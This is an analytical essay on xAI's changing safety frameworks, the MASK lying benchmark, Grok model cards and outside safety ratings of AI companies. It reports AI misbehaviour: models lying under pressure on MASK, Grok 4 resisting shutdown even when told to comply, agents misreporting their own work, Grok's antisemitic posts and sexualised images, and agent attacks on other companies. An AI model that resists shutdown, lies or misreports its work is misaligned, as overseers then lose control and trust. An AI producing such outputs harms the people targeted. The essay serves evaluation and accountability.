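xAI also loosened what it had said about emergencies. According to the draft, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat and "would temporarily fully shut down" a system if letting it run made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. In August both became things that xAI "may" do. The draft had called these potential steps, so the old promise was weaker than it sounds. Even so, it is hard to see why a company that has already judged a risk unjustifiable would want to keep the option of running the system.

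xAI wrote that exact loss-of-control scenarios were "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", and that a superintelligent AI "hypothetically might" escape its developers. Six months earlier, Musk had put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. One might expect the word "speculative" from LeCun, but xAI's statement is compatible with Musk's, since one can estimate the chance of a disaster without knowing how it would unfold.

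By publishing the framework, xAI became one of the few developers with a policy of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including xAI.

### How MASK works

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying from being wrong. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and that the model intends the listener to accept. A model that sincerely gives a false answer is inaccurate but honest.

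Each of the test's 1,500 examples concerns a fact that people can check, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. (It was 11.4 percent.) The test then has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model a reason to lie. They might, for instance, ask it to write a press statement for a politician who wants poverty to look rare.
2. They ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief.
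3. A second language model works out what each answer claims, and a program compares the claims. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie.

The score is the share of examples in which the model lies. An example does not count as a lie if the model dodges the question or has no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time.

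Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of the examples, the highest rate among the ten models whose figures the paper lists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 26.6 percent. A limit of 50 percent required xAI to improve on its older model, but it was not a demanding standard for the industry, because eight of the ten models would have passed.

A model could meet the limit without ever telling the truth under pressure. If it lied in 49 of 100 examples and dodged the other 51, its score would be 49 percent. xAI was therefore prepared to release a model that lied in almost half of the examples. Such a model wouldn't necessarily lie to its users that often, because Ren and colleagues chose situations that pressure a model to lie.

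xAI's remedies were to train Grok to be honest and to instruct it, in the standing instructions that precede every conversation, not to deceive the user. Ren and colleagues tried a similar instruction on two small Llama 2 models, and it raised their honesty scores by 12.2 and 8.8 points. They concluded that this left much room for improvement. Newer models may follow such an instruction more reliably.

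### Could MASK detect the danger Musk describes?

MASK measures how readily a model says things it does not believe. This behavior is one of Musk's worries, and he blames it for HAL 9000's madness. MASK is also a natural choice for xAI because the company's plan for safety is to build truth-seeking AI.

MASK is much less useful for finding an AI with bad values. Its questions cover topics such as poverty rates, so a model could answer them all honestly and still want to get rid of people. MASK also does not count silence or evasion as lying, so a model could use either to hide a plan. When a model does lie on MASK, it is often obeying a user whose request gave it a reason to say something false, whereas Musk fears an AI that stops doing what people want.

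*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay published about two weeks after the framework, says MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That is a slight overstatement, because developers increasingly rely on what models report about their own work, and a model that lies easily is harder to supervise. A high MASK score would therefore be a useful warning, though a low one gives little reassurance. When the essay was republished a week later, it added that xAI had not replied.

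xAI had conceded part of the point in the framework. It wrote that sound, realistic tests are hard to build and that a model may behave differently if it recognises one. Meta has met the same difficulty with Muse Spark. But xAI went on to say that its models did not show high levels of worrying tendencies in real-world settings, and it gave no figures for that claim.

### The framework since the SpaceX merger

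xAI next revised its rules on 30 December 2025, to comply with California's SB 53. It kept both limits in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) but described them as one consideration among several. The benefits of a release, it wrote, might outweigh the risk that a test had identified. Its example is reasonable: a model that is good at hacking could do more good than harm in the hands of trusted defenders. The draft had contained the same exception, but next to the statement that safeguards were adequate only within the limits. That statement had gone by December.

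The current version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026, four months after SpaceX bought the company. It sets no numerical limits and does not mention MASK.

| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on lying (MASK) | Under 50 percent, as an example | Under 50 percent | Under 50 percent | None |
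| Limit on answering restricted biology and chemistry questions | None | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 | None |
| Limits on valuing power | Examples only | None | None | None |
| Shutting down a system that makes a catastrophe more likely | "would" | "may" | "may" | "may" |

In other respects the June version is the strongest. xAI now assesses four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It took this list from the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the only chapter it signed, so signing seems to have had some effect. xAI also now says it will not even develop a model unless the risks are acceptable, whereas its 2025 limits applied to releasing one.

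xAI also became more worried about hacking. In December it reasoned that its models were less able than a human professional, and it relied on their basic training to refuse criminal requests. By June it accepted that the most advanced models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it described additional training, filters and monitoring. It had previously claimed only enough security to stop thieves who do not work for a government. Its security goal must now take account of state-sponsored attackers as well.

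xAI says that it reviews "risk tiers" for each danger, with a safety margin, but it does not say where the tiers lie, so it is unclear what risk it considers "acceptable". Anyone who saw Grok's MASK score could compare it with 50 percent, but outsiders cannot check results against limits that xAI has not published. Meta's promise to keep risks "within acceptable levels" has the same problem.

xAI promises a full assessment at least once a year and says that it "may" run smaller ones when it updates a model. Its next two flagship models came out five weeks apart. It does say that evaluation is a precondition of public release, so the yearly assessment is not the only check, but most new models could reach the public between one full assessment and the next.

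### From Grok 4 to Grok 4.6

xAI had promised in Seoul to report publicly what its models could and could not do. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with an hour-long demonstration, in which Musk called the model "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI released no model card with it. A week later, in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) noted that other laboratories had been late with such reports, but that xAI appeared to have skipped its own entirely. The company said it had tested the model internally.

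xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch and the same day as the framework. For those six weeks the public could use the model but had only xAI's word that anybody had checked it. This was the model that later resisted shutdown in most trials, even after researchers told it to comply.

On 26 August xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for a coding model, and The Information reported that the company had violated its new safety framework with the model. xAI had tested the finished model for worrying tendencies before releasing it, so it would have known the results in time. It meant the model for programming but acknowledged that people could also use it as a general chatbot. If the report is right, xAI released a model that its framework should have held back, within a week of publishing the framework.

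xAI published model cards regularly after that. In the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published in September, xAI judged the model a low risk for both misuse and loss of control. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Grok 4.20 can run as a group of cooperating agents, but xAI did most of its tests on a single agent. Single-agent tests could easily miss group behaviour like that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

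xAI no longer takes long to publish a model card after releasing a model. It released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, and Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The first edition of the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed six days later, under the company's new name, SpaceXAI. The card for Grok 4.6 is dated 12 August, the day the model came out according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

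SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports some good results. With its safeguards on, the model refused every dangerous request in xAI's own sets of biology and chemistry questions. It complied with 0.04 percent of a standard collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, down from 0.73 percent for Grok 4.5. But on a different collection, StrongREJECT, compliance rose from 1.5 to 3.9 percent. The model complied with 6.9 percent of harmful or borderline hacking requests, while rival models complied with between 23 and 36 percent. xAI wrote the hacking test and has not published it, so the comparison deserves some caution. Outside evaluators tested an unrestricted version of the model and, according to xAI, confirmed the company's findings about its hacking ability.

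xAI's account of the biology results is harder to accept. The company writes that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, but the June 2026 framework it cites does not state any. Without safeguards, the model scored 67.4 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test. That is three times the experts' average that xAI quoted in 2025, if it scored the test in the same way, and more than four times the example limit in its draft. xAI concludes that the model would give limited help to someone already trained. This may be true, because knowing the answers is easier than doing the laboratory work. Meta drew a more cautious conclusion about Muse Spark, which also did better than experts.

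The card covers loss of control in the least detail. Its section on the model's behaviour has two tests, one for flattering users and one for dishonesty, called MASK-Rectified. On the latter, Grok 4.6 was dishonest 1.9 percent of the time and Grok 4.5 0.67 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with Grok 2's 63 percent, because xAI changed the scoring so that a false statement no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

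There is a case for the change, because an actor who says he is the king of Denmark is not lying. But Ren and colleagues had already tried to leave out clear role-play and fictional settings. Some of their examples ask a model to write something that would deceive other people, such as a false press statement, which misleads readers even if its writer was playing a part. xAI did not also publish a score under the old rules, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the scoring.

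The Grok 4.5 card included a more useful measure of honesty, FalseClaimBench, which checks whether an agent did the work it reported doing. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. This test is closer to the problem of control because people who supervise agents depend on such reports. xAI kept the test when it revised the card on 20 July but left it out of the Grok 4.6 card.

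Neither card includes a test of whether Grok allows people to shut it down, although shutdown is part of xAI's own definition of control and an earlier Grok had failed such a test. The cards do report how well the models can help build their successors. Meta treats that ability as a danger, but xAI lists it among the models' strengths, under research and development "enablement".

### Antisemitic posts and sexualised images

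xAI's most notorious failures concern Grok's public posts and images. On 8 July 2025, the day before the launch of Grok 4, the chatbot posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Nobody mentioned the episode at the launch. Axios reported that Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please" and that xAI would fix the problem.

Around the turn of 2026, users of X discovered that Grok would turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images and post them publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British communications regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations. X first limited the feature to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. On 22 January, the media-review organisation Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". Its *AI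 Risk Assessment* (2026) criticised Grok, whose app has a minimum age of 13 in Apple's store, for poor age checks and failing content moderation.

These failures hurt people, but they differ in kind from human extinction. A chatbot that insults Jews or undresses strangers in pictures has not escaped anyone's control in the sense that Musk means. A company could also choose to be permissive about speech and strict about weapons. xAI presents itself in roughly this way, advertising "non-intrusive" safeguards for Grok 4.5 while putting dedicated filters on biology and chemistry. If Grok is ruder than its rivals because Musk wants it to be, its rudeness is not evidence of how well xAI could contain a dangerous system.

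The antisemitic posts are more informative because, by Musk's account, xAI did not want them. xAI had released a chatbot without knowing how it would behave, and if its tests were no better, it would not know how a more dangerous model would behave either. Musk's explanation was that the chatbot had been too eager to please, which researchers call sycophancy. Six weeks later, in its August framework, xAI named sycophancy as one of two tendencies that may make loss of control more likely.

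Both episodes also show a weakness in a safety measure that xAI recommends, Grok's presence on X. In its 2025 frameworks, xAI said that this lets the public examine the model's behaviour and the company respond quickly. It repeated the claim on 30 December, just as the trouble with the images was beginning. Public scrutiny reveals faults after they have done harm, which is tolerable only when somebody can delete the post and correct the model. It would not work for instructions that help someone make a virus, because a user can get them in a private conversation and keep them.

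Content moderation is also the easier task. The harm is visible, tests are easy to run, and xAI could have drawn on other companies' years of experience. Its repeated failures at moderation are a reason to be less confident that it will manage the harder task. This is only moderately strong evidence, because different people may do the two jobs, and xAI may care more about weapons than about pictures.

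### Staff and memberships

*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026, with two founders and at least six other researchers leaving within a few weeks. One of those founders, Jimmy Ba, had led both research and safety. The same person had therefore been responsible for making xAI's models more powerful and for deciding whether they were safe, and xAI had to replace him in both roles. His departure does not show a disagreement over safety, since people leave companies for many reasons, particularly around a merger.

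xAI answers its critics in general terms in *Trust & Safety*. It says it builds safety tests into every stage of a model's development, publishes detailed model cards and hires safety researchers. The cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 support the claim about publishing. The statement about hiring does not give the number of people doing safety work, which matters because the company can release two flagship models in five weeks.

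xAI's record of cooperation with other developers is mixed. In December 2025 it cited the Frontier Model Forum's methods for testing models as a standard that it follows, although it is not a member, and in June 2026 it dropped the reference. A few weeks later Musk proposed that rival laboratories inspect each other's models before release.

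## Whether a leader's estimate predicts a company's practice

Musk puts the chance of annihilation by AI at 10 to 20 percent, but xAI's current safety rules contain no numerical limit. Meta now tests its models for loss of control, although LeCun, who used to work there, puts the chance near zero. A company's practice contradicts its leader's estimate only if a company that took the estimate seriously would act differently.

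### Acting on the two estimates

Expected deaths are the number of people at risk multiplied by the probability that they die. For 8 billion people, the 0.01 percent that others attribute to LeCun gives

8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000 expected deaths,

and the lower end of Musk's range gives

8 billion × 0.1 = 800 million expected deaths.

An extinction would kill everyone, so the calculation gives a probability-weighted average rather than a forecast. It is useful for valuing precautions. Safeguards that halved the smaller risk would save 400,000 lives in expectation. American agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million when they assess a regulation, so these safeguards would be worth about $4 trillion, more than 250 times what Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI. Even someone who accepts the lower estimate has good reason to want serious safeguards.

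Stuart Russell is one of the experts who grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks. In the winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), he asks for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he describes as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. Over a century, that comes to about one in a million, or 0.0001 percent. If LeCun's supposed 0.01 percent covers a century, it is 100 times Russell's limit. If Musk's 10 percent covers a decade, it is about 1 percent a year, a million times the limit. LeCun's estimate would meet the limit only if he literally meant that AI doom is less likely than an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

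One could argue for a looser limit because AI may do far more good than a power station. If AI prevented one in 50 of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths for a single year, it would save 1.2 million lives, more than the 800,000 expected deaths under LeCun's estimate. To make up for the 800 million expected under Musk's, it would have to prevent every death in the world for more than 13 years. If we ignore future generations, someone with LeCun's estimate can reasonably favour building AI with good safeguards, while someone with Musk's needs a much stronger reason to go ahead.

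A company can't decide how much to spend on safety from a risk estimate alone, because the value of the spending depends on how far it lowers the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent but thinks nothing can change it has no reason to pay for safeguards. An estimate may also assume that safeguards will be in place, as LeCun's does, so a company that used it to justify skipping them would undermine the basis for the estimate.

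### Three tests of tracking

A leader's estimate tracks a company's practice if safeguards are stronger where the estimate is higher and weaker where it is lower, and if the estimate is the reason. There are three ways to test this:

1. *Across companies.* Companies whose leaders give higher estimates should have stronger safeguards.
2. *Over time.* When a leader's estimate rises or falls, the company's safeguards should follow.
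3. *By route.* The leader must have the power to turn the belief into decisions, and there should be signs of having done so.

How a leader's estimate would affect a company's safety practice matters because a correlation between the two could have another cause. The practice could even affect the estimate, since a leader with an excellent safety team might feel safer and give a lower estimate.

The comparisons across companies and over time need a common measure of safety practice. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which the institute publishes about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from published documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in six domains, which cover 37 indicators. An A counts as 4,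 a D as 1 and an F as 0. The institute averages the experts' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains. No company scored above a C+, although the experts grade against a fixed standard and every company could get an A.

### Comparing the companies

Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta was fourth with 1.32, a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got a D-. xAI failed with 0.65, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral also failed.

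Dario Amodei's estimate of catastrophe is about as high as Musk's, but Anthropic and xAI scored two full grades apart. Meta, whose best-known scientist had considered the danger negligible, scored twice as high as xAI. Mistral's result better supports a link between leaders' estimates and practice. Its leaders have been the most dismissive of the dangers of advanced AI, according to the Future of Life Institute, and it came last.

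Only Anthropic, xAI and Meta have both a score in the index and an estimate here from a leader or former scientist, and Meta's estimate is from a man who had left. Three companies are too few to show whether estimates predict practice. Ranked at random, they would match the order of their leaders' estimates one time in six, so even a perfect match would have been weak evidence. The comparison between Anthropic and xAI is more informative, because both have leaders with high estimates, yet Anthropic has the best score in the index and xAI has a failing one.

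Companies also get some credit in the index for their leaders' words, because one of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. If every indicator had equal weight, this one would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, or at most about 0.07 points. The experts choose their own weights, so its real influence may be larger or smaller. xAI failed even though this indicator should help it, since its owner often talks about annihilation.

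### Comparing editions

Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. An earlier edition, from summer 2025, graded seven companies.

| Domain | Meta, July 2025 | Meta, Dec. 2025 | Meta, July 2026 | xAI, July 2025 | xAI, Dec. 2025 | xAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
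| Risk assessment | D | D | D+ | F | D | D- |
| Current harms | D+ | D+ | D- | D+ | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D- | D | D+ | C- | D | F |
| Information sharing | D | D- | D+ | C+ | C | D |
| Overall score | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

Existential safety is the domain closest to what LeCun and Musk disagree about. It covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of the models it uses internally, its own safety research and its support for outside safety research. Both companies received the same failing grade in all three editions, even though the two men's estimates were far apart.

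Two companies that both get an F can still differ, however, because there is no lower grade. The Future of Life Institute counted nine papers by Meta between 2023 and May 2026 on preventing extreme risks from AI, and none by xAI. (Anthropic had 46.) It found no strategy for existential safety at either company, but the experts welcomed Meta's first efforts on the subject. Meta had also promised to report to the authorities on the risks of using its models internally. The institute found no public plan from xAI for monitoring its models in internal use. So Meta was doing more than xAI about the danger of AI catastrophe, even though Musk thinks it far more likely than LeCun does.

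Meta had started improving before LeCun left between the last two editions, so his departure alone can't explain its rise. It failed the first edition in 2024, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and had a D by July 2025. By the summer of 2026, it also had to obey a new law and assess a more dangerous model, either of which could explain the change. The experts noticed a shift in Meta's attitude to risk after what the institute calls a leadership reshuffle. If a leader's beliefs caused that shift, they were more likely Alexandr Wang's than LeCun's, because Wang had the authority to act on them.

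xAI's score nearly halved between the last two editions while Musk's stated estimate stayed the same, so something else must have lowered the score. The estimate may still have an effect, because xAI might have done even worse under an owner who saw no danger. Testing for that effect over time would require a leader whose estimate changed, and neither man's has.

### How far to trust the grades

Much of the change in the two companies' scores comes from governance and information sharing, where grades depend heavily on what a company discloses. In the other four domains, Meta's letter grades average 0.90, 0.90 and 0.93 in the three editions, and xAI's average 0.65, 0.58 and 0.43. These averages are rough, because each letter covers a range of scores, but they suggest that Meta was ahead of xAI in all three editions and barely improved overall in these domains. Its better grades for risk assessment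 and its framework were offset by a worse one for current harms. The two companies changed places largely because Meta became more open and xAI less so.

The survey probably contributed to this. Of the two companies, only xAI answered it for the winter edition and only Meta for the summer edition. Answering is one of the information-sharing indicators, and nearly half of the 35 questions concern whistleblowing, which is part of governance. A company that doesn't answer therefore loses credit for answering and the chance to describe its unpublished policies. The Future of Life Institute says that xAI shows no evidence of a meaningful safety team, which could mean that xAI has no such team or that it has one and did not tell the institute.

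The evidence on xAI was also out of date. The sheets the experts received listed xAI's August 2025 framework as its latest, but the company had revised it in December. The December version made the limits less binding, so it might not have raised the grade. The June 2026 version covers more dangers, but it took effect 27 days after the cut-off. Events since then could also lower Meta's grade, particularly the disclosure in August that one of its models had hacked another company.

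The panel changed as well, from six experts to eight and then seven. Six people served on both of the last two panels, and the scores of the three leading companies moved by less than 0.1 between those editions, so the experts probably graded those companies about as strictly as before. Among the other companies, only Meta improved. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55, slightly more than xAI's. The experts may have become stricter with companies that disclose little, in which case xAI's fall is weaker evidence of a change at xAI itself. The institute also added indicators for safety incidents and military use, which may have lowered grades for current harms.

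The Future of Life Institute wants to influence companies as well as measure them, and says it intends its index to create "reputational pressure". It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and its president, Max Tegmark, debated LeCun in Toronto. It also organised a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe, and companies gain marks on one of the index's indicators for endorsing that statement. A company will lose marks if it says that loss of control is a fantasy or that regulation does more harm than good.

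Musk signed the 2023 letter and gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. If his money or their shared views influenced the index, they would probably have helped xAI. The institute's sympathies could still explain part of Meta's low grade, but they make xAI's low grade harder to dismiss.

### Other ratings

The best independent check is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), in which academic researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. It measures only transparency, so a company could get a high score by publishing everything about a dangerous model. xAI scored 14 out of 100, tied for the lowest. Meta was in the middle group, but its score had fallen 29 points, or about half, since 2024. IBM came first with 95.

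This supports the view that xAI is behind Meta, though only on openness, and makes Meta's record look less like steady progress. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta had been the most transparent but was the least by 2025. LeCun was its chief AI scientist throughout, and his view of the risk did not change. The researchers revised their indicators for 2025, and the average score fell from 58 to 40, so some of Meta's decline may reflect the new method or a wider trend.

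AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, focuses on preventing extreme risks and gives little weight to disclosure. In July 2025 it gave Meta 5 percent and xAI 3 percent, while that month's AI Safety Index ranked xAI ahead. This reversal would be expected if xAI's early lead in the index came from openness. Meta scored 28 percent for supporting safety research and xAI scored zero, but xAI scored higher for sharing information about risks. The two scorecards are not fully independent, because the index uses Stein-Perlman's list of safety papers.

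xAI's poor ratings go back further. In October 2024 the nonprofit SaferAI rated six companies on how they manage risk, and *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reports that xAI came last with 0 out of 5. Meta was also in the lowest category, "very weak". Musk gave his estimate of 10 to 20 percent in Riyadh the same month.

### From belief to decision

LeCun's estimate is a poor test of whether a leader's estimate predicts a company's practice, because he did not control Meta's safety decisions. Mark Zuckerberg does control them, but he has not given an estimate. xAI is a fairer test because Musk has given an estimate and controls the company. His belief has had little visible effect on its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, the experts who graded the companies described a "gap between Musk's communications and corporate communications/actions".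 They noted that xAI was silent on most policy questions, apart from Musk's own support for California's SB 1047.

xAI's legal form is an example. In April 2023, a month after its founding, it became a benefit corporation, a company with a stated duty to society as well as to its shareholders. Musk endorsed Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent in March 2024. Two months later, xAI gave up its benefit status and became an ordinary company again. The status would not have forced xAI to test its models more carefully, and Meta and Google are ordinary companies too. Still, someone who expected a company like his to put humanity at risk would have had a reason to keep the duty.

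Anthropic has taken a more formal route. It is a public benefit corporation, and five trustees with no financial stake in it choose a growing share of its board, so that the company can put long-term safety ahead of profit. This arrangement does not depend on the chief executive keeping the job or continuing to give a high estimate. But even with this structure and a worried leader, Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell behind.

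### Why words and conduct differ

One explanation is competition, which would lead companies to loosen their rules at about the same time, whatever their leaders believe, and to make their promises depend on what others do. The evidence fits this well. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now promises a delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several of the twelve companies they studied measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall everywhere at once. But competition affects every company, so it better explains why all the scores are low than why xAI's is half of Meta's.

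The law explains the timing of some changes. If companies act mainly to comply, they should revise their rules around legal deadlines and do least where the law requires nothing. This fits what happened: both companies revised their rules around the time SB 53 took effect, and xAI later used the EU code's list of dangers. According to the Future of Life Institute, leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address a company's strategy for existential risk, the domain with the worst grades. Tegmark also blames the weak results on a lack of regulation (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*).

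SB 53 may even have encouraged companies to write vague frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. A violation is easier to prove if the company has promised to keep its model's rate of lying below 50 percent than if it has promised "acceptable" risk. xAI deleted its numerical limits six months after the law took effect, but there is no direct evidence that it did so because of the law, and the fine is tiny for a company that SpaceX valued at about $250 billion. The law also applies to Meta, so it does not explain the difference between the two companies.

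Lack of money explains very little, since Anthropic scores twice as high as Meta, a richer company. Many of the missing measures are also cheap. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could score 54 percent on their scale by adopting the best practices already in use at its competitors, compared with the median of 18 percent. The gap was widest in governance, where a company can improve by naming a senior risk officer or giving auditors a role. Most of the companies had not documented having such an officer.

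xAI may be behind Meta on safety because it lacks skilled staff and Musk's attention, which are scarcer than money. The company has lost at least half of its founding team, including the man in charge of safety, and Musk has other businesses to run. He could believe everything he says about AI and still spend little time turning it into instructions. This explanation is hard to test from outside, and an owner who ranked the danger as highly as Musk seems to, given his estimates, could appoint someone else to do the work.

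Fatalism could produce the same result, because someone who thinks that nothing can lower the risk may warn about it and do little. In July 2026 Musk said that his philosophy was to enjoy the ride. But xAI's ratings were already very poor in 2024, when he still supported a law to restrain developers. His fatalism is also mainly about control. He thinks that people can influence an AI's values before it outgrows their control, which should have led xAI to work harder on values. Instead, the company dropped its proposed test of whether Grok values power, and the institute found no published safety research by xAI.

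Leaders may also make statements for effect. A warning is easy to make, and it makes a company's product sound powerful and attracts researchers who care about safety. If an estimate serves only these purposes, it should stay the same while the company does whatever suits it, which describes Musk and xAI fairly well. The Future of Life Institute calls companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" and names xAI as one of three examples. The institute is referring to reassuring messages, though, and Musk's estimate of a 20 percent chance of annihilation is a warning. Musk was also warning about AI years before he had an AI company to promote, and the bill he supported in 2024 would have applied to xAI.

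LeCun could also be suspected of insincerity, since a low estimate helps anyone who wants to release models openly or raise money for a new kind of AI. Even if he were insincere, that would tell us little about Meta's safeguards, because other people decided on those. Outsiders could hardly tell whether Musk was insincere about the risk or sincere but neglectful of safety at xAI. His support for rules that apply to every company is some evidence of sincerity. A costly safeguard that xAI adopted before its rivals would be better evidence, but xAI's published frameworks and model cards do not contain one.
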